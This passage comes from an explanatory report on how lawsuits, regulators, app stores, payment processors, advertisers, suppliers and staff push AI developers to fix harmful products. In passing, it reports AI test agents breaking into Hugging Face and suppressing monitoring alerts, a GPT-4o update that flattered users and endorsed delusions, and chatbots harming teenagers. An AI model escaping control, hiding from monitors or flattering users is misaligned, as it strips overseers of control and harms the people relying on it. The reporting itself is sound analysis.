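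Much the same thing happened with Seedance 2.0, a video generator from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. ByteDance launched the tool on February 12, 2026, according to WDWNT's *ByteDance Improving IP Safeguards in AI Model*, and Disney sent a letter the next day. By February 16, ByteDance was promising stronger safeguards, Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026) reported, but it didn't specify them. The Motion Picture Association replied that it needed "far more than general statements", according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). In early March, the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) still described ByteDance's response as short on specifics.

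These four cases probably make legal letters look more effective than they are, because a letter that a company ignores rarely makes the news. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, alleging that it had ignored their letters and kept releasing new versions.

### The families of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a Florida federal court on October 22, 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of intense conversations with the company's chatbots. Garcia also sued the company's founders and Google, which had rehired them and licensed the company's technology.

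As the suit became public, Character.AI announced that it would reduce sensitive content for minors and remind users when they had been chatting for an hour. It also described a pop-up with a suicide hotline, but said it had added this recently, so at least that change came before the suit.

Two Texas families sued on December 9, 2024. On December 12, the company announced a separate model for teenagers, and Texas's attorney general opened an investigation the same day. Three days is too short to build a model, so although the families' suit could have affected when the company announced it, Garcia's suit is more likely to be why the company built it, if either suit was the reason.

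In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case, which made a trial much more likely. The company had argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech, but the judge wasn't prepared to accept that at that stage. The court also treated the chatbot as a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), so Garcia could argue that its design was defective.

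Character.AI announced the end of open-ended chat for minors five months later, on October 29, and completed the change by November 25. In the weeks before the announcement, the company had faced the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry, California's new law, the Senate bill, Disney's letter, a Senate hearing at which Garcia testified, and new suits from three more families. In its announcement, the company mentioned news reports and regulators but no lawsuits. This omission is weak evidence about its motives, since a company's lawyers would be unlikely to let it credit the people suing it.

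In January 2026, court filings revealed that Character Technologies and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. The terms are confidential. The agreements can't have caused the end of open-ended chat six weeks earlier, though settlement talks may have been going on by then.

OpenAI moved faster after a similar suit. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued on August 26. The same day, OpenAI conceded in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It also promised parental controls, which it launched 34 days later, on September 29. Parents who linked their account to their child's could set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, switch off some features, and get an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress.

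Several others were pressing OpenAI during those weeks:

- **August 25:** The coalition of 44 attorneys general warned AI companies about harm to children.
- **September 5:** The attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about the deaths. They were also reviewing its plan to restructure as a business, which gave them unusual influence.
- **September 11:** The Federal Trade Commission sent its orders.
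- **September 16:** Adam's father testified at the Senate hearing.

OpenAI promised parental controls before all of these pressures except the letter from 44 attorneys general, which went out only a day before the promise. The suit therefore best explains the timing of the promise. The later pressures may have made it harder to postpone the launch. OpenAI may also have been working on the controls already, and nothing published so far rules that out.

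The Raine case has moved slowly. On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered it coordinated with about a dozen similar cases and paused them all until a trial judge was available, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the families' lead lawyers in August. By December 1 the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product.

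State governments have brought similar claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful.

| Case | Public date | Legal pressure | First action | Effective fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky voice | May 13, 2024, or earlier | Two letters by May 20, 2024 | By May 20, 2024 | Same day, by removal |
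| Disney and Character.AI | September 2025 | Letter, September 18, 2025 | By early October 2025 | Partial |
| Studios and Sora 2 | About September 30, 2025 | Expected lawsuits; statement, October 6, 2025 | October 2025 | Not established |
| Studios and Seedance 2.0 | February 12–13, 2026 | Letter, February 13, 2026 | Not known | Not established |
| Garcia and Character.AI | October 22–23, 2024 | Suit, October 22, 2024 | By October 23, 2024 | November 25, 2025, at the earliest |
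| Raine and OpenAI | August 26, 2025 | Suit, same day | September 29, 2025 | Not established |

### Why the owners got quicker answers

A copyright owner can make a more believable threat than a bereaved parent can. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company willfully copies, and the owner doesn't have to prove any financial loss. The owner of 100 films copied this way could therefore threaten to seek up to $15 million. A family has to prove that the chatbot contributed to a death, which the developer will dispute, and it may not be clear which legal standard applies. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. But courts have typically treated software as a service rather than a product, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), and OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a service.

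The owners' problems were also easier to fix. Character.AI could search its catalog for Darth Vader, but recognizing that a teenager has grown desperate over weeks of conversation is much harder. A fix that makes the chatbot less of a companion may also make it less popular. And a studio may accept a license fee, as Altman's offer to share revenue shows, so the company doesn't have to remove anything.

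With so few cases, it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from who sues and how much from the fix they request. One suit by a private individual suggests that the fix matters a lot. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because her ex-boyfriend had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. About a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), a judge ordered the company to keep the man's account locked until a hearing in May. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order only made an existing fix harder to undo. Still, a week is quick for a court, and it probably helped that she asked for one specific thing that OpenAI could easily do.

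### How a lawsuit makes waiting expensive

The risk of another death gives the company a financial reason to hurry, whereas damages for a past death, like any fixed fine, don't grow if it delays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each week of delay carries a 1% chance of another death that would cost the company $20 million in court. The expected cost of waiting a week is then $200,000. After the first lawsuit, the company can no longer say that it didn't know about the danger, so a jury might add punitive damages. If that triples the likely award, the expected cost of waiting a week rises to $600,000.

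Lawsuits can also hurt companies through discovery, the stage in which each side can demand the other's internal documents. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) points out that a company that eventually wins may still have to hand over its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments well before trial. In New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta, filings that became public on January 26, 2026 quoted internal documents in which Meta's safety staff objected to romantic chatbots for minors. Meta had announced three days earlier that it would cut teenagers off from its AI characters. It must have known what it had given the state's lawyers, so the documents may have hastened that decision, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

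Insurers could also push for fixes by charging more for a chatbot without safeguards or refusing to cover it. There is no well-documented case of an insurer getting a developer to change a chatbot. Some insurers would apparently rather not cover AI claims. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude them from some policies. A developer that lost coverage would have to pay more of the damages caused by its own delays, which ought to make it more careful, provided it has enough money to pay them.

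### Does a repair count as an admission?

A company that repairs its chatbot after a death might worry that the family's lawyers will use the repair against it in court. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence mostly prevents this. If someone takes a step that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the other side can't use that step to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. Lawmakers didn't want to punish people for making things safer. A later repair is also poor evidence of earlier fault, since people learn from accidents they couldn't have foreseen.

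The rule has gaps that matter for chatbots. Lawyers can still bring up a repair for other purposes, such as to rebut a company's claim that no safer design was possible. The rule also protects only changes made after the injury. OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, so the rule would cover them in the Raine case but not in the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026 and whose father is also suing OpenAI.

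State courts have their own rules, and California's gives less protection than the federal one. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that its rule doesn't apply to strict product liability claims, which don't require proof of carelessness. The families in San Francisco are making that kind of claim. If the judge decides that ChatGPT is a product, they may be able to show a jury OpenAI's later safeguards as evidence that the earlier version was defective. If the judge decides it's a service, they probably won't be able to use those safeguards to prove fault.

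The court in *Ault* didn't think this would discourage repairs. It reasoned that a mass manufacturer wouldn't leave a product dangerous and risk many more lawsuits just to keep one piece of evidence from a jury. The chatbot cases so far support that view. Character.AI and OpenAI both announced changes on or about the day they were sued, and OpenAI was sued in California, where *Ault* applies. But the harm in these cases was already public. A company that finds a fault before anyone has sued might still hesitate to fix it, and outsiders would rarely hear about that.

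Companies probably have more reason to fear explaining a fix than making one. Rule 407 protects the repair itself, but courts often admit statements and internal reports about what went wrong. The Raines' lawyers can quote OpenAI's admission about long conversations, for example. This may partly explain, as McGregor suspected, why so few companies volunteer a detailed account of an incident.

### Facebook's housing advertisements

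Facebook took more than six years to deal with discrimination in its housing advertisements. Publicity came first, followed by promises, a retest and two settlements. On October 28, 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that it had bought a housing-related advertisement on Facebook that excluded Black, Hispanic and Asian American users. US law has banned discriminatory housing advertisements since 1968. Private plaintiffs sued within a week.

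Two weeks after the story, Facebook promised to stop advertisers from using these categories in housing, job and credit ads, and in February 2017 it announced a system to catch such ads. That November, ProPublica repeated the test by trying to buy dozens of rental ads that excluded groups such as Black people, Jews and Spanish speakers. Facebook approved every one, and blamed a failure of enforcement.

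The National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook in March 2018. A year later the company settled this suit and several others for nearly $5 million. It agreed to build a separate system for housing, job and credit ads, where advertisers couldn't select people by age, gender or ZIP code. It also agreed to let the groups monitor its progress.

The settlement covered the choices advertisers made but not Facebook's own. Once an advertiser has chosen an audience, Facebook's machine learning system predicts which people in it are most likely to respond and shows them the ad. Researchers led by Muhammad Ali and Piotr Sapiezynski showed in 2019 that this could skew an audience by race and gender even when the advertiser had excluded nobody. The US housing department charged Facebook over the same problem that March, nine days after the settlement.

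In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, formerly Facebook, and settled the same day. Meta agreed to change the delivery system and meet numerical targets for how closely the people who saw an advertisement matched those eligible to see it. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 62% of the views, the gap is 12 percentage points. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the gap to 10 points or less for sex in 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered, and for estimated race or ethnicity in 81%. An outside reviewer checked the results, and the court could enforce the agreement until June 2026.

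Meta began using the new system in January 2023. The case almost certainly caused this, because the agreement describes the system and no law or competitor required anything like it. The $115,054 fine was the legal maximum, but it was too small to have been the reason, since Meta earned that much in about half a minute that year. The company had more to fear from a long trial over how its advertising system worked, and the agreement then made it harder to stop halfway.

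Basileal Imana and colleagues tested Meta's system with real advertisements in 2025 and found that it reduced the gaps. It also raised the cost of reaching each person, so advertisers reached fewer people with the same budget. The researchers objected that the agreement counted views instead of people and let Meta meet its targets by showing housing advertisements to fewer users overall.

Even so, these terms did far more than Facebook's promises had. They specified which system had to change, set a numerical target and a deadline, and provided for a paid outside reviewer. The confidential settlement with Garcia may also contain good safeguards, but outsiders can't tell whether Character.AI is following them. Public terms can even bind a company that regulators have failed to restrain. Clearview AI has ignored European fines, but in May 2022 it settled an Illinois suit by agreeing to stop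 offering its face database to most private buyers anywhere in the US.

### California sues after OpenAI has begun to change

California's suit against OpenAI came too late to explain the company's first changes. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a report on August 26, it said it was isolating its tests better, restricting their internet access and adding monitoring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

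The suit could still make the changes broader or more lasting. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI could not relax court-ordered safeguards at will, as it can its own. Bonta also notes that in October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, so the first round of changes evidently hadn't solved everything.

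The fines are less of a threat. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If each of the more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents counted as one violation, the total would be a little over $400,000. The total could be much larger if the state counts differently, as it may well do, such as by counting each customer who read a misleading promise.

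Discovery may matter more than either. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had told the public about only 27 of those incidents and that it answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A judge can now order the company to hand over the rest. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with the state and that every major AI lab has the same problem. If the state wins or settles, the fairest test of the suit's effect will be to compare the terms with what OpenAI was already doing on November 16.

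## Do app stores, payment firms, advertisers and suppliers force fixes?

Apple can remove an app from its store, and a payment firm can stop handling a website's card payments, under contracts that the other company has already accepted, whereas California needs a judge's agreement before it can make OpenAI change anything. The cost-of-delay model predicts that threats from such gatekeepers will work well. In the documented cases, gatekeepers acted within days once they decided to, but they had often left the product alone for months or years, and most acted only after an outsider complained.

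### Apps that undress people

An app store can block an app's new downloads, updates and in-app purchases. In January 2026, while Apple was privately pressing xAI over Grok, the Tech Transparency Project, which investigates large technology companies, searched Apple's App Store and Google Play for words such as "nudify" and "undress". It tested the apps it found on AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. *Broken Promises*, its report, says that 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in the App Store could undress the woman or put her in a bikini or other minimal clothing. Because 38 of the apps were in both stores, there were 64 different apps, with 705 million downloads between them.

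Both stores already had rules against this. Google's policy prohibits "apps that claim to undress people". Apple's vaguer policy prohibited "offensive" or "just plain creepy" content.

The group and CNBC contacted Apple the week before they published. According to MacTech's *Apple and Google's app stores continue to host dozens of 'nudify' apps* (2026), Apple said on Monday, January 26, that it had removed 28 of the apps, but the group could confirm only 24 removals that day. It later confirmed 27. Techyes (2026) reported that Apple restored two of the 28. Google first said it had suspended several apps, and hours later it had removed 31. Each store therefore took down more than half of the apps on its list in about a week, under rules it could have applied earlier.

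Some developers fixed their apps instead of losing them. The Polish company Bizo Mobile strengthened the nudity filter in its Android app on January 23, after the group asked for comment, and said the iPhone version would take longer. When the group retested two other apps, DreamFace and RemakeFace, for its follow-up that April, neither still produced nude images of a woman, but both still produced images of her in a bikini. This is decent evidence that the threat of removal can change how an app behaves, although the developers of DreamFace and RemakeFace didn't explain their changes.

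New searches kept turning up more apps. For its follow-up report, *Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project tested the top ten results for seven search terms. About 40% of the apps could undress women (18 of 46 in Apple's store and 20 of 49 in Google's), and both stores were running paid ads for some of them. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google seven. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand and found that 109 could make fake nudes and 16 more refused only some attempts, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*.

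One of the apps in the April tests ran on xAI's technology. It warned users that xAI might process their pictures, then produced a topless image on request. Grok's own app refused to undress women in the same round of tests. Whatever changes Apple had persuaded xAI to make to the Grok app, they did not stop xAI's model from producing such images in another developer's app. That developer said it had not known this was possible and tightened its settings.

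Officials then began to press the stores directly. On April 1, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) sent Apple a list of questions, including how many such apps it had found through its own checks, and asked for answers by May 1. No removals are known to have followed. In July, San Francisco's city attorney demanded the removal of eight named apps from Apple's store and five from Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Pal's *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (2026) reported that several were gone from Apple's store two days later.

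On October 16 Apple changed its written rules to require apps to actively prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones. A separate new rule threatens developers with expulsion from Apple's developer program if their apps present one function at review and later switch on another, according to Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*. Apple made the change after hearing from the same investigators, who were about to publish again, according to 商傳媒's *科技巨頭防線失守* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of reporting by *The Guardian*.

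Three days later, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reported that test accounts registered to a 13-year-old could get 135 undressing apps. The rise from 64 doesn't show that such apps had become more common, because the group searched differently each time. Apple removed 25 apps and Google removed six during the study, but the removed apps still worked on phones that already had them, so removal from a store stops only new users.

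In early November, reporters exposed a network of more than 400 apps and websites that looked harmless until installed (Gangwar, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, 2026). Apple removed 19 more apps, according to *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (AppleInsider, 2026). On November 18, the three senators who had written about Grok in January asked both stores how they catch repeat offenders and monitor apps after approving them. *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (Senator Wyden's office, 2026) also describes a letter asking Meta why it kept running ads for such apps.

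Outsiders have so far done much of the work of finding harmful apps in the app stores. When they name specific apps, the stores remove most of them within days, much as Google deleted the particular health summaries that a newspaper had quoted. The stores are responsible for finding the rest, and outsiders' repeated discoveries suggest that they were doing it badly.

### Civitai and the card processors

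A payment firm can cut off most of a website's income. People share image-generating models on Civitai, including many trained to reproduce a particular person. 404 Media had been reporting since 2023 that people used the site to make pornography of real people without their consent.

Websites that accept cards depend on a payment processor, which depends on a bank that must follow the rules of networks such as Visa and Mastercard. Since 2021, Mastercard has required banks to ensure that adult sites document the age and consent of everyone shown. A fake nude can hardly meet that requirement if the person shown did not consent. Civitai has not said which rule its processor applied, so Mastercard's rule is only a likely reason.

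In April 2025, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped people from earning money with images of real people, and made those images harder to find. It did this under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*. But Civitai told users in a question-and-answer page that the processors had decided it was "still outside their comfort zone", and card payments stopped on May 23.

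The day before, Civitai had announced that it would remove all models and images depicting real people, including innocuous ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and says it had to be finished that week. Civitai had already lost its old processor by then, so it was acting in the hope of finding a new one. It told users who wanted the earlier rule changes reversed that reversing them would end any chance of accepting card payments again.

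Few companies have described outside pressure this openly. Civitai said who was asking, what they wanted and by when. It had a reason to exaggerate, since blaming the payment processors made an unpopular decision easier to defend. It also cited new laws, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported, and the Take It Down Act had become law that week. That act doesn't require a site to delete an innocent picture of a celebrity, or to do it within days, but the payment talks explain both the deletions and their speed.

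Users had started copying the models before the ban took effect, and more than 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face, another model-sharing site, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A similar site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models, giving the same reason (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*), which probably made the remaining copies harder for a casual user to find. Civitai later split into two platforms, partly to make card payments possible, and said it wanted AI that "can never be shut down by a payment processor".

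### A supplier suspends a toymaker

A model supplier can cut off a deployer faster than any other gatekeeper can, by blocking its API access. OpenAI did this to FoloToy, a Singapore company that sold Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear that used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. On November 13, 2025, the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a US consumer organization, reported that the bear had discussed spanking and bondage and explained how to find knives (Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*).

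OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reported that OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a week for violating its policies. In that time, FoloToy also stopped selling all its toys while it audited them. In Briefly's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*, PIRG's RJ Cross called the withdrawal "a good step, but far from a systemic fix".

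The suspension seems to have been over by the end of the month. FoloToy restarted sales within weeks, and Futurism found that customers could run the bear on two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest models. AFP, citing FoloToy's website, reported that the bear had moved to Coze, a chatbot platform owned by ByteDance. Both could be true, since the company offered a choice of models. Nobody is known to have published a retest showing that the bear had become safe.

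Suspending the toymaker also let OpenAI treat the fault as a customer's misconduct. FoloToy had chosen to put a general chatbot in a children's toy, but OpenAI had trained the model that answered the questions. A supplier in this position can punish its customer with little harm to itself and leave its own model unchanged.

| Case | Public date | Pressure | First action | Effective fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
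| Undressing apps | January 27, 2026 | Questions to the stores, week before | By January 26, 2026 | None across the stores; partial in some apps |
| Civitai's models of real people | 2023 | Processors' demands, by April 2025 | April 2025 | Not established; copies moved elsewhere |
| Kumma the teddy bear | November 13, 2025 | OpenAI's suspension, within about a week | Sales halted, November 2025 | Not established |

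### Three advertiser boycotts

Each advertiser controls only its own spending, although advertisers are often grouped with app stores and card firms. Advertisers can stop spending the same day and need no written rule to do so. They usually stop because they fear their ads will appear next to something offensive.

| Boycott | Who left | Revenue | What the platform changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2017 | The British government, AT&T, Verizon and others, over ads on extremist videos | Parent company Alphabet's rose 23% that year, to $110.9 billion | Stricter limits on which videos could carry ads |
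| Facebook, July 2020 | More than 1,000 advertisers, over hate speech | Rose 22% in July–September, to $21.5 billion | Labels on politicians' rule-breaking posts, an outside audit, a civil rights executive |
| X, November 2023 | Apple, Disney, IBM and others, over antisemitism | Advertising of about $2.5 billion in 2023, against $4.5 billion in 2021 | Little; X sued a critic and later some advertisers |

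Facebook could wait out the boycott because its 100 largest advertisers supplied only 16% of its revenue. If all of them had left for a month, it would have lost about 1.3% of a year's revenue. Millions of small businesses supplied most of the rest and had no better place to advertise. Facebook still made some concessions, which the boycott's organizers considered inadequate.

X lost far more advertising revenue and conceded less. Bloomberg's estimate of $2.5 billion implies that this revenue fell 44% in two years. Much of the fall came before November 2023, because advertisers had been leaving since Elon Musk bought the company a year earlier. Musk owned most of X, could absorb the losses, and told the departing advertisers in obscene terms to go away. Boycotts have since become riskier to organize in the US. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission approved a merger of two large advertising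 groups on condition that they not steer spending away from publishers because of their politics.

There is no well-documented case of a developer changing a chatbot or an image generator because advertisers left, though some advertisers may have complained in private. The closest case is YouTube. After advertisers left in 2017, Google said it had switched to new machine learning models for deciding which videos were safe for advertisements. The change moved ads away from some videos, but viewers could still be shown many of the same videos without ads.

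### Who pays for the chatbots

Advertisers' influence over a developer depends on how much of its revenue they supply. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which by its own account supplied about 80% of its revenue at the start of 2026, and it has promised to keep advertisements out of its chatbot, Claude. OpenAI earns most of its money from ChatGPT subscriptions and from businesses. In February 2026 it began showing advertisements in the US to users of the free version and the cheapest paid plan. Reports the next month put its advertising revenue at an annual rate of $100 million, well under 1% of the company's total. That share has probably grown since, but it would have to be much larger before losing advertisers hurt OpenAI as much as losing subscribers would.

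Google and Meta depend more on advertising, which brought in about three-quarters of Alphabet's revenue in 2025 and nearly all of Meta's. But those advertisers pay to appear in search results and social feeds, so they would have to abandon Instagram to punish Meta for a chatbot, and the 2020 boycott suggests that few would stay away for long. Grok's developer now belongs to SpaceX, which earns most of its money from satellite internet and rocket launches, so X's advertisers matter less to its owner than they did in 2023.

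Advertising in chatbots may not produce much pressure for safer answers either. OpenAI says it keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, and from users it believes are under 18. Like YouTube's new models, this policy protects advertisers without changing what the chatbot says. A company that sells advertising also has a reason to keep people chatting longer.

Business customers probably have more influence over Anthropic, and over the part of OpenAI that sells to companies. A few spend enough that losing them would noticeably reduce revenue, and many can switch to a rival's model with modest changes to their software. They are likely to press for fixes to faults that hurt them, such as leaked data or broken code. A bank that uses a model to review contracts has little reason to ask how the model talks to lonely teenagers. Customers can also press developers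 to loosen safeguards. In February 2026 the US Defense Department moved to blacklist Anthropic after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

### Paid, selective and secretive

Critics object that app stores earn money from the apps they are supposed to police. Sherman (2026), who campaigns for the women's group UltraViolet, argues in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that the stores do the bare minimum and that state attorneys general will have to force them to do more. The 135 apps in the October study earned $3.9 billion, which Sherman wrongly gives as Apple and Google's earnings. The stores take up to 30%, so their share was at most about $1.2 billion. Even that overstates their profit from digitally undressing people, because many people must use apps with 5.5 billion downloads for other purposes.

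The apps in the January study had earned $117 million, which gives the two stores at most $35 million over several years. Alphabet took in more than that every hour in 2025. The cost of checking every app after each update is therefore a better explanation than greed for commissions for why the stores left the smaller apps alone. Money is a more plausible motive for keeping popular apps that do many things, because removing one would cost the store significant revenue and anger users. Apple removed dozens of obscure apps but never carried out its threat against Grok.

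Enforcement is also selective. Stripe's rules barred "adult content and services", but 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non Consensual Porn* found the payment processor serving Civitai and another AI image site. Stripe later dropped a gift-list site popular with dominatrixes while AI pornography sites kept using its service (404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes*). In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, on the same day the US Justice Department asked it to. App stores and payment firms can fairly reply that nobody could police millions of apps and merchants evenly, and that removing some harmful products is better than removing none. That excuses a store for missing a disguised app, but not a processor for serving a well-known site that its own rules exclude.

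Secrecy is harder to defend, because the reasons for it no longer apply once a case is over. A private warning can get a repair sooner, since the developer doesn't have to give in publicly, and publishing detection methods would help people evade them. But Apple could have published the dates of its demands to xAI in February without helping anyone evade detection, and Civitai's payment processors could have said which rule the site had broken. EU law already requires app stores to give a developer reasons when they remove its app, but it doesn't require them to tell the public when a threat of removal led to a fix.

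## What can safety teams and staff inside a company get fixed?

App stores and payment firms mostly acted after outsiders complained. A developer's own staff can notice a fault much earlier, sometimes before any customer has used the product, but they still have to persuade managers to act, and they can fail. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, despite doubts its staff had raised. The company later described those doubts and explained why it went ahead anyway.

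### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

OpenAI says it checked updates to ChatGPT in four ways. Automated tests measured skills such as math and coding. Experienced staff chatted with the model to see how it behaved, which they called a "vibe check". Safety tests mainly covered ways a malicious user could do harm, and failing them could block the release. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, preferences and usage.

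The update did well in the automated tests, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the staff who chatted with it said its behavior "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time. The company had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the impressions of a few staff, and released the update.

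Those numbers were weaker evidence than they looked because the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal used in the update's new training reward. People tend to approve of answers that flatter them, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery was likely to do well in the test.

After the Sunday-night prompt edit, OpenAI finished the rollback around Tuesday, April 29, about five days after the release began. According to VentureBeat (2025), the rollback followed widespread user reports that the model was supporting even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI says it was watching both internal signals and user feedback that weekend, so outsiders can't tell how much the complaints influenced the decision. They must at least have made the case against the model easier to argue than before the release, when skeptics could offer only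 an impression.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, attributed the sycophancy to too much reliance on short-term feedback. It did not mention the testers' doubts and gave readers no sign that anyone inside the company had noticed a problem. The software developer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin". In a later note, Willison (2025) welcomed the fuller account of May 2, in which OpenAI disclosed the testers' doubts and described the release as "the wrong call".

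In the May 2 account, OpenAI also promised to change how it approves releases. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was staff impressions and the A/B test looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It also promised to announce small updates and describe their known limitations. Outsiders could check the announcements, but not whether OpenAI was giving testers' doubts more weight.

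### Shane Jones writes to the authorities

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, had much less success inside his company. In November 2023, he began testing Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time, though he did not work on the tool. He found that it added unrequested violent or sexual content to pictures. He told Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and the executives in charge of the tool, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Jones said that Microsoft did not address his concerns and later asked him to take down an open letter about them.

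After three months of making internal reports, Jones wrote on March 6, 2024, to Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and to Microsoft's board, which he asked for an independent investigation. He had repeatedly asked the company to withdraw the tool until it was safer, or at least to change its age rating on phones, according to ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*. Microsoft responded that it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels", Fortune (2024) reported.

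Two days later, the tool blocked prompts such as "pro choice" and "four twenty", which had produced some of the offensive pictures, and refused to draw children playing assassins with assault rifles, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). These changes fell far short of what Jones had asked for. The tool still produced Disney characters and violent car crash scenes, even though "car accident" was an example he had given Khan.

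The change very probably resulted from Jones going public, since it came after two days of publicity, and months of private reports had produced nothing visible. It is less clear whether his letters or the press coverage mattered more. CNBC had repeated his tests and published the results on the day he sent the letters, while the FTC only acknowledged receiving his letter. Blocking particular phrases is also consistent with a company reacting to a news story. Some of the changes may already have been in progress, since a Microsoft spokesperson said the company constantly monitors and adjusts its filters.

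Microsoft reacted quickly to the prospect of a lawsuit from Disney, which had more influence than an employee's list of disturbing images. In November 2023, as Jones was starting his tests, the company blocked certain terms in its Bing image generator because users were putting Disney's logo on their pictures, according to press reports collected in OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023).

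### Two or three people at xAI

The size of a safety team should affect what it can get fixed, but few companies publish figures. The *Washington Post* investigation of Grok found that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. CNN reported that three people who had worked on safety at xAI announced their departures around the time Grok's undressing images spread. A team that small could hardly have tested an image generator properly before each release, let alone monitored how millions of people used it.

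Comparisons with other developers are difficult because companies define safety work differently. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that the number of people at OpenAI working on the risks of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. That count excluded many others who worked on the safety of ChatGPT as a product.

More staff would not necessarily have changed the outcome at xAI, because people there and at X had already warned managers about the problem. OpenAI had far more people and a formal review, and still released the flattering model. At both companies, some people noticed the problem but others had the authority to go ahead, and a larger team would not by itself change that.

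### Tests that reached outsiders

In two cases from 2026, the harm began in a company's own tests and affected people who were not its customers. The way the company tested its models needed fixing, so safety staff had more control over the fix than they usually have over changes to a product.

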